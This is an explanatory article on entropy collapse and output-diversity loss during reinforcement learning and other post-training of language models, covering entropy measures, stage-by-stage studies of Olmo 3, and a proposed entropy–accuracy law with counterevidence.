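# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of language models

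## What is the entropy of a language model, and how is it measured?

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in the randomness of a language model's output during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives scores for them and is adjusted to favour those that score well. Before this training, a model usually spreads its probability over several plausible continuations at many points in a text. Within a few hundred training steps, sometimes fewer, it may put nearly all of its probability on one continuation at almost every point. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the result as probability mass concentrated on a limited subset of the vocabulary.

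Researchers who train models to reason about mathematics and code worry about a collapse in policy entropy because a model that keeps producing the same attempt has little new to learn from. The collapse also matters for an argument in AI safety that a model that samples at random among good options will pursue an imperfect reward less single-mindedly than one that always takes the top-scoring option.

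### From scores to sampled tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes the prompt and the text so far as input and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far.

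Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Two candidate tokens with logits of 2.2 and 0 have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, or odds of nine to one. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to one and raises the likelier token's probability to about 0.988. Doubling the temperature from 1 instead takes the square root of the odds, giving three to one, or probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In the limit as T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature changes how the sampler uses the network's scores but nothing inside the network.

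Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. With p set to 0.7, the choice in the example above is no longer random, because the first token passes the threshold alone. So the softmax distribution can have some entropy even when sampling always picks the same token. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) accordingly treats its spread and the variety of the sampled text as separate quantities.

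### The entropy of one token, and the average

Shannon entropy condenses a probability distribution into one number:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that maximum is about 11.5 nats, far above the average entropy of any working model. Raising e to the power of the entropy H gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely choices that would have the same entropy.

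| Probabilities of two tokens | Entropy in nats | Effective options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 1.06 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.01 |

Entropy is a property of a position in a text, not of the token sampled there. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy can therefore differ between two places where the same word appears in one response.

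Verma (2026) computes entropy in two lines of code in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models. The code takes the softmax, then sums −p ln p over the vocabulary and averages over positions. This requires the full probability distribution. Outsiders who rely on the token probabilities that some companies return through their APIs get only part of it, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) warns that entropies computed from this partial data are probably slightly too low.

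Policy entropy, the figure on most training charts, is the average of these token entropies over many responses to many prompts. Papers differ in how they calculate this average. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the total entropy of all tokens in a group of responses by the number of tokens, so longer responses count more. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages within each response first and then across responses, so all responses count equally.

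The choice of average can change the result. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) computed close variants of both averages in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, before instruction tuning, their results work out to about 1.27 nats per token with tokens weighted equally and 1.67 with responses weighted equally. It is therefore risky to compare entropy figures from different papers, even when the prompts and temperature are the same.

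Entropy is also spread very unevenly across positions, which an average doesn't show. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. It was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of them and above 0.672 nats at the top fifth, close to the entropy of a coin toss between two tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the least uncertain 60% of tokens adding almost nothing to the total. The near-certain tokens are mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas, while the uncertain ones tend to be connecting words such as "however", "thus" or "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction.

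### Why small averages still leave many responses

A model's probability of producing a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the entropy of the whole response equals the expected sum of the token entropies at each step. Cheng and colleagues prove this for responses of varying length, counting stopping as one of the choices at each step.

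Small per-token entropies add up over a long response. A response of 1,000 tokens at an average of 0.25 nats per token has a total entropy of 250 nats, which corresponds to more than 10¹⁰⁸ equally likely responses. If training then lowers the average to 0.01 nats, which would look like zero on most charts, the total is still 10 nats, or about 22,000 equally likely responses. A model that is nearly deterministic at the token level therefore need not give the same response every time.

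Responses can have the same policy entropy but differ greatly in how often the most likely one appears. Ten nats is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 22,000 responses, but the actual responses need not be equally likely. The ten nats might come from about fourteen even two-way choices, with every other token fixed, in which case no single response is common. They might instead be spread evenly over all 1,000 positions, each with roughly a 0.13% chance of producing something other than the most likely token. The most likely response would then appear in about 27% of samples. Real models concentrate their uncertainty at a minority of positions, so they are presumably closer to the first case, though the arithmetic alone cannot settle that for a given model.

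Cheng and colleagues measured the total entropy of language model responses, sampling 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task and computing the entropy at each token over the 100 most likely tokens. Google's Gemma-3-12B, after instruction tuning, averaged 16.2 nats per response on coding tasks, or about 0.04 nats per token. This is low, but 16.2 nats still corresponds to about 11 million equally likely programs. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.7 nats per response before instruction tuning and 40.5 after.

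Some papers call this whole-response quantity policy entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, defines policy entropy as a sum over complete responses. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) notes that the two meanings are often confused and that training systems usually log the per-token average. A reader who sees "policy entropy 0.05" can safely assume it is the per-token average.

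### Wording, meaning and answers

Researchers compare several of a model's responses to one prompt to measure whether they differ in ways a user would care about. Token entropy does not measure this, because eleven million programs may all implement the same algorithm with different variable names.

Researchers usually measure variety of wording by counting distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so the raw proportion of distinct n-grams makes short responses look more varied than they are. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, correct for this with a measure called EAD, which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random drawing.

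Measuring how much responses vary in meaning requires a way to compare their meanings. One common tool is an embedding model, a network that maps each text to a list of numbers so that texts with similar content are close together. The average distance between pairs of responses then measures semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses, ranging from 1 when all are alike to the number sampled. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several responses, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups. If six of ten responses reach one conclusion and four reach another, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, however differently the ten are phrased. *Semantic Energy* (2025) motivates such measures on the grounds that token entropy may miss differences in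 meaning between responses.

A model's responses can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. On a story-writing task, the version trained to reason step by step scored 0.80 on variety of wording, compared with 0.23 for the original model, but its semantic diversity was 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the original.

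Token entropy is loosely related to meaning. Cheng and colleagues found that prompts with higher entropy per token yielded more semantically diverse responses, after controlling for length. The relationship was nearly three times as steep in instruction-tuned models as in the original models, so the same fall in token entropy implies a different loss of semantic diversity depending on the model. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used to plan the reasoning. Most reflect alternative phrasings or variations in a calculation that leave the approach unchanged.

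This is in tension with the view of Wang and colleagues, who call high-entropy tokens forks in the reasoning. Part of their evidence is an experiment that changed the temperature separately at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and at the rest. Moderately raising it at the high-entropy positions improved competition scores and lowering it there hurt them, whereas raising it at the other positions could produce nonsense. Both findings can hold if a few real forks account for most of the effect and the many other uncertain positions matter little.

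When a task has a checkable answer, the simplest measure of useful variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model solves every problem in 10% of its attempts, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 1 they score 10% and 50%. At k = 64 the first reaches 99.9%, but the second stays at 50% because it fails the same problems every time. Karouzos and colleagues found a less extreme case on a set of school mathematics problems. The original Olmo 3 model was right in 56% of single attempts and the reasoning version in 93%, yet all the versions they tested scored between 94% and 97% at pass@16. Training had made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

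### What a training curve plots

The two main kinds of reinforcement learning used to train language models differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. In the loop described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights. Developers usually also penalise the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua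 University, a mathematical response scores +1 if its final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. RLVR developers often drop the penalty for drift.

The algorithms update the model using each response's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the average for the same prompt. They use this instead of the raw score because a score of +1 means little on a problem that the model always solves and a great deal on one that it nearly always fails. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

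Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are the standard algorithms. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected score from each point in a text, and estimates each token's advantage against that prediction. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

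giving every token in a response the same advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, with rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87. Tokens in the correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and tokens in the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, the advantage is zero throughout and the group contributes nothing to the update. Both algorithms reuse each batch for several updates and limit, or clip, how far any one token's probability can usefully move from its value when the sampler drew it.

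Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, and a good option with very low probability is unlikely to be sampled. To encourage exploration, older algorithms added an entropy bonus to the training objective, a term that rewards the policy for spreading out its probability. Xu and colleagues trace this bonus to Mnih and colleagues (2016) and Haarnoja and colleagues (2018).

A training curve plots policy entropy against the number of training steps. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, starting each step with 32 prompts and eight responses to each. The model's entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and then settled close to zero. Verma also uses the term collapse for a slower decline, from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, in a model learning to search for information.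 There is no agreed threshold at which a decline becomes a collapse.

Each point on such a curve is an average over the responses the policy was writing at that stage of training. The average can therefore fall because the policy has grown more certain in the same situations, or because it now writes more predictable text, such as code or routine algebra. To separate these two causes, Wang and colleagues ran models from different stages of one training run over the same fixed set of responses. The fifth of positions with the highest entropy stayed largely the same, with an 87% overlap between the original model and the fully trained one.

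High or rising entropy does not guarantee healthy exploration. The DAPO developers saw entropy climb in some runs as responses grew longer, and excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repetition. Falling entropy is ambiguous too, because, as Yu and colleagues state, the entropy of a whole response is the exact sum of three parts: uncertainty about whether the response will be correct, variety among correct responses weighted by how often correct responses occur, and variety among wrong responses weighted by how often wrong responses occur.

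The size of a fall in entropy does not measure how much useful variety a model has lost. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly half the time, always with the same text, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely wrong responses. Its entropy is about 4.1 nats. Training that removes every error reduces this to zero without losing any useful responses. Suppose another model always answers correctly, choosing evenly among eight responses that each use a different method. Training that leaves it with one of them reduces its entropy by only 2.1 nats, but removes seven ways of solving the problem.

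Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RLVR algorithms and compared the token entropy of correct and incorrect responses to the same questions. Incorrect responses had higher entropy in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 10. They ran each configuration only once and used a single family of models, so the size of the gap could well differ in other runs or models.

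## Which stage of training narrows a model's outputs?

Most chat and reasoning models are trained in several stages, any of which could make their outputs less varied. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. Next, developers usually optimise it for preferences, either with RLHF or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. Many now add RLVR at the end.

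Studies that measured the base model as well as the final model found that much of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning begins, though the amount varies greatly with the training data. Earlier researchers had attributed the narrowing to RLHF.

### The early case against RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) compared the stages on a summarisation task. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied PPO with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. From each model they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They measured how much the 16 differed in wording (with EAD) and in meaning (with embedding distance), and used a third measure to look for contradictions between them. They also measured how much single summaries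 of different posts differed from one another, to find out whether a model uses one style whatever the prompt.

For a single post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, while the contradiction measure barely differed. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and found the same large gap at every size. These are the scores for the largest one:

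| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, 16 summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, 16 summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, one summary of each post | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, one summary of each post | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each of the 16 times it summarized a post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's did. Kirk and colleagues did find a small drop in diversity across posts in LLaMA and in most of the smaller OPT models. They present it as the first rigorous demonstration of mode collapse across prompts, but the evidence for collapse within a prompt is far stronger.

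The RLHF model's summaries were less diverse than the SFT model's, but GPT-4 judged them better, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Increasing the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model, did not restore the diversity.

Kirk and colleagues' main finding rests on summarization. On a second task, following general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models, though they suspected this was because their measures suit short texts. They also compared RLHF only with SFT and did not report how varied the base model's outputs were, so their results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

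OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a different kind of evidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, using the probability GPT-4 assigned to each answer letter as its confidence. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The base and post-trained versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training seems to have changed how the model spread its probability more than what it knew. However, the calibration test only measured confidence on a single token, and a model can become less calibrated without producing less varied outputs.

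Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) gathered such findings in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review of RLHF's weaknesses. They classed mode collapse as a problem that better methods could solve within RLHF. They thought it plausible that the change of objective was part of the cause, since pretraining trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning trains it to assign high probability to high-scoring responses.

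They also pointed out that narrowing can be an improvement. If a model assigns a 90% probability to "yes", replying "probably" every time is better than replying "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" otherwise. In other cases people want the spread itself, such as a balance of men and women among the fictional characters a model generates.

Casper and colleagues also wrote in their review that RLHF had harmed GPT-4's calibration, but OpenAI's statement is about post-training as a whole, and its report mentions supervised data as well as RLHF.

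Later researchers disagreed about which stage narrows a model's outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured models after each step of a controlled pipeline. SFT and reward-based training had different effects on token-level diversity and on the diversity of whole outputs, so the answer depends partly on which kind researchers measure. In a 2026 survey, Karouzos and colleagues found one study that attributed narrower stories to DPO, another that attributed narrowing in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third that attributed narrowing in reasoning to SFT. They argued that no existing study had separated the effects of the training method from those of the training data.

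### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues' April 2026 study is the most detailed answer so far. It covers 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints along three lines of training, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

The Think line learns to reason step by step before answering. It goes through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, using a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from the Think model after its SFT stage and goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, with the reasoning traces removed. It then goes through DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models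 go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

The 15 tasks include summarisation, programming, mathematics, story-writing and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, removed any reasoning trace and compared the final answers. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

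| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On all 15 tasks, nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity happened during SFT. The loss was largest on tasks where one solution method dominates. After SFT, the model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 54% on harder geometry problems.

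Instruct's figure of −38 is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first left the Think checkpoint with only 38% of the base model's diversity. The second started from that checkpoint, used examples from more sources, and raised diversity to 62% of the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rebound might come simply from retraining a collapsed model on anything new.

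DPO removed 23 points from Instruct, more than a third of what the model had left, and 4 points from Think, about a tenth of what it had left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has a stronger effect when the preferred and rejected responses differ more under the model, and that in a model that has already collapsed, both are close to its usual answer, so DPO has little difference to increase. They did not test this explanation directly.

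Reinforcement learning narrowed outputs the least on average, but some of its effects were large. On GSM8K, Instruct lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage, the largest loss from any single stage other than SFT. Think gained a little diversity on most tasks, mainly code and summarisation. The two models probably differed because Think had almost no diversity left when this stage began, while Instruct still had some for the reward to act on.

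The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, which is good evidence that rewards need not destroy diversity. Models trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99%, and those trained on pass-or-fail code rewards kept 88%. But the RL-Zero models did not improve much. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, about the same as the base model and far short of the finished Think model's 93%. In story-writing, they kept about all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons with it. Perhaps the models stayed varied partly because the training changed them so little. These results don't show how much diversity would survive if reinforcement learning alone raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy to 93%.

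### What the models lost

The average distance in meaning between two responses fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different responses a set contains, was about 3.4 for 16 samples from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 samples from the finished models. On GSM8K, the finished models' Vendi score was 1.3, so the other 15 samples added little to the first.

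Variety of wording mostly held steady or increased over the same training, as in the story-writing example above. But reinforcement learning reduced it on nearly all tasks, even in the Think line, where variety of meaning rose slightly. Someone who tracked only distinct phrases would therefore have missed the loss in variety of meaning at SFT and seen a drop at reinforcement learning, the stage that harmed variety of meaning least.

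The Think line lost the most diversity on tasks where narrowing is hardest to defend. It lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, and 79% on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. For every model, taking the most common of 16 answers on TruthfulQA scored lower than taking a single answer, because the samples agreed on the misconception.

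Skipping the reasoning step does not seem to make a model's outputs more varied. Karouzos and colleagues placed an empty reasoning block at the start of the Think models' responses, so that the models went straight to the answer. Accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but semantic diversity did not change at any stage of training or in any category of task, apart from slight rises on story-writing and one instruction-following benchmark. The test is somewhat artificial because the models were never trained to answer this way, but it suggests that the narrowing lies in the weights and that users can't undo it by switching off the reasoning.

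Part of the lost diversity was no loss at all, because it consisted of wrong answers. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured the fall in diversity among all 16 responses and then again among the correct ones only. This resembles the split that Yu and colleagues made for entropy. The share of the fall that remained after discarding the errors differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct responses |
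|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Even the last figure depends on the measure. The Think model's correct programs on HumanEval were still very similar in structure. On GSM8K, by contrast, the base model's correct answers already had little variety, with about 1.7 effectively different correct responses, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished models.

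The remaining loss of diversity makes it less useful to sample many answers and take a vote. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model. The two models started with about the same accuracy, so this difference can't simply reflect how much room each had to improve.

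Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that describe only the form of the input, so the model has to invent what the program does. They counted two programs as different if they gave different outputs on the same test inputs, but not if both crashed. They ran this test on base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and used an AI judge for a parallel test on 100 creative writing prompts.

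The preference-trained models were often less diverse on ordinary measures, but they scored higher than both the SFT and base models on the measure that took quality into account. Their working programs were less varied, but they produced so many more of them that the total variety was greater. A user who wants ten usable ideas may therefore be better off with a preference-trained model.

### Data, method and one-sided training

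The loss that SFT minimises helps explain why the examples matter so much. It is the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability the model gives each one. If half the examples for some kind of problem use algebra and half use a diagram, the loss is lowest when the model uses each method half the time. If every example uses algebra, the loss is lowest when the model always does. A model that fits its examples well is therefore about as varied as they are, and two related teacher models supply a narrow set. Under reward maximisation, if algebra scores even slightly better on average, the policy with the highest expected reward uses it every time, however often it appears in the data, unless another term in the objective prevents this.

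This may also explain why the Olmo 3 results differ from those of Kirk and colleagues. Their SFT model had learned from a varied set of human-written summaries, and its outputs were still highly varied when RLHF began, so RLHF had plenty of variety to remove. In Olmo's Think line, two teacher models had already narrowed the outputs before the reinforcement learning stage. The two studies also differ in the kind of reward, the tasks and the temperature, so this is a guess at the main reason, and others may contribute. It does fit how DPO behaved in the Think and Instruct lines.

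Much of the narrowing that people attribute to reinforcement learning therefore happens before it starts, at least in models that went through SFT on a narrow set of sources. Developers who want varied outputs have reason to look at where their SFT examples come from before they change the reinforcement learning algorithm. Broader examples alone may not help much, though. They delayed the loss of variety, but after the later stages Think and Instruct ended at similar levels, 38% and 34%, despite their different data.

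*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) shows in a controlled experiment that SFT, DPO and RLHF can all produce a narrow default when the training signal favours one kind of answer. The experiment used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that expressed opposite sides of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained separate copies of a model towards each side of six such differences, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They then tested the models on held-out questions, including some on topics absent from training.

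SFT, DPO and RLHF all shifted the models' default answers towards the trained side. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly every held-out question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Dierking and colleagues warn that their scales of training pressure are not comparable between methods, so the results can't be used to rank the three by how much they narrow a model. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the training of a deployed model, which mixes many aims.

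They also measured whether a model can still give the other answer when a user explicitly asks for it, which ordinary diversity scores miss. At the start of training, the models could argue either side on request. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whichever one the prompt called for. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. In only a small share did it recognise that answer and choose the other anyway. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability and left the default answer mostly unchanged. So a model that has settled on one default answer may or may not still be able to give the others on request.

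The Olmo 3 study's prompts did not ask for a different approach or an opposing view, so the 62% lost at SFT may include variety that a better prompt could recover. The study also covers one family of models at one size, and the Think and Instruct lines differ in several ways besides the breadth of their examples. Showing that breadth was the cause would require training two models that differ only in breadth. Sampling settings matter too. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout for an even comparison, but Olmo's developers recommend 1 for the base model.

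The study's diversity scores also don't measure how the models reached their answers. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before measuring anything, so two outputs with different reasoning but the same final text count as identical. They did not record token entropy either. Reinforcement learning could therefore have driven policy entropy close to zero across thousands of tokens of reasoning in the Think model, during the same stage in which its answers became 4 points more diverse.

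## How far does entropy fall with verifiable rewards, and what does it cost?

Policy entropy usually falls steeply early in RLVR training, while single-attempt accuracy rises. Some researchers think the model gains accuracy by losing randomness and stops improving once it has none left. Others have raised accuracy just as much without this fall in entropy. Researchers also disagree about whether a trained model, given many attempts, can still solve every problem its base model could.

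### The measured falls

In early 2025, *DAPO* reported entropy collapse when GRPO was used to train Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose base model, on mathematics problems. Policy entropy fell quickly, and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. The trained model averaged 30% on the 2024 AIME, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reached 47% with reinforcement learning on the same base model. Collapse alone can't explain that 17-point gap, because the paper also found noisy rewards and unstable training.

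They released about 17,000 of their problems, and two other groups used these to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Xu and colleagues' run, entropy started at about 0.25 nats and collapsed within 50 steps. Jin, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured 0.37 nats before training and report 0.018 for GRPO with four updates per batch, a drop from 1.44 to 1.02 in the effective number of options per token. Their starting value is nearly 50% higher than Xu and colleagues' even though the model and the problems were the same, presumably because the groups sampled or averaged differently.

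Entropy seems to fall further when each batch is reused more often. Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Xu and colleagues saw nearly the same collapse with one update as with eight, but they raised the learning rate almost threefold for the single-update run, which may have compensated for the fewer updates.

Step counts from different papers are hard to compare because the number of responses per step varies. Xu and colleagues used 256 responses per step, so 50 steps cover 12,800 responses. The DAPO system generates 8,192 responses per step and would pass that total in two steps.

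In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the remaining two-thirds of training changed entropy and accuracy little.

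Entropy can also fall more slowly. Verma's search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, lost a little over 60% of its entropy over 250 steps. Verma's plot interpolates between a few logged values, so we can't tell from it whether most of the drop came early. As entropy fell, the agent's attempts at a given question became more alike and their scores stopped differing, which left GRPO with no advantages to learn from. The run still looked healthy because nothing crashed. In some of Verma's later runs, though, low entropy went with productive learning, and Verma advises reading entropy alongside validation scores.

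### A proposed law linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also fitted an equation to their runs:

R = −a e^H + b

In the equation R = b − a·e^H, R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The term e^H is the effective number of options per token, and accuracy rises by 0.1a each time this number falls by 0.1. Entropy can't go below 0, where e^H equals 1, so accuracy can't go above b − a.

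Suppose a model scores 20% at an entropy of 0.4 nats and 60% after its entropy falls to 0.1 nats. Fitting these two points gives a ≈ 1.03 and b ≈ 1.74. The maximum score is then about 71%, so reducing entropy from 0.1 nats to zero can add only about 11 points, however long training continues.

The equation has only two constants, yet it closely fitted every run, including curves with more than 200 points. Cui and colleagues also fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code, and the predictions of final accuracy were off by 0.5 and 1.9 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, three algorithms that compute advantages differently all gave the same curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so a developer could estimate a large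 model's final score from smaller models in the family without training the large one.

They conclude that the model trades entropy for performance, and that extra computing power buys little once the entropy is gone.

The close fit is weaker evidence of a trade-off between entropy and accuracy than it seems. At entropies this low, e^H is approximately 1 + H, so the equation is nearly linear. Any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will lie near a straight line when plotted against each other. Updates that reinforce correct responses could raise accuracy and lower entropy at the same time, even if the gain in accuracy does not depend on the loss of entropy.

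Xu and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a ceiling that depends only on the model and the data. Their two versions of GRPO both drove entropy to almost zero on the same problems, but the single-update version averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, while the eight-update version averaged 45.5%.

Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal. Researchers who used other starting models, or trained on responses that the current policy had not generated, saw different entropy patterns. They also argue that the ceiling exists because entropy runs out, not because it is inherent to reinforcement learning, so preventing the loss of entropy should lift it.

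### Raising accuracy while entropy stays level

Jin and colleagues tested the trade-off directly by stopping entropy from falling. They used adaptive entropy regularisation (He and colleagues, 2025), which adds an entropy bonus to the training objective only when policy entropy drops below a threshold. The bonus grows by a fixed amount at every step while entropy stays below the threshold. While entropy is above it, the bonus is off and its stored size shrinks. Jin and colleagues set the threshold to the model's entropy before training, 0.37 nats, measured on 1,000 training prompts.

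Entropy fell sharply at first, then rose again and hovered around the threshold. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose from 10% to 34%, slightly above the 31% that ordinary GRPO reached. If accuracy gains required a loss of entropy, a model whose entropy ended up roughly where it began should have improved very little. Cui and colleagues' equation covers only runs without such an intervention, so the result does not contradict their fitted curves, but it does undermine their explanation for them.

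The table compares the two runs. The mathematics rows average five benchmarks, and the last two rows average one coding benchmark and one instruction-following benchmark. Average accuracy is the share of correct responses among 64 attempts at each problem.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with entropy held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy, nats | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.31 |
| Mathematics, average accuracy | 20.4% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
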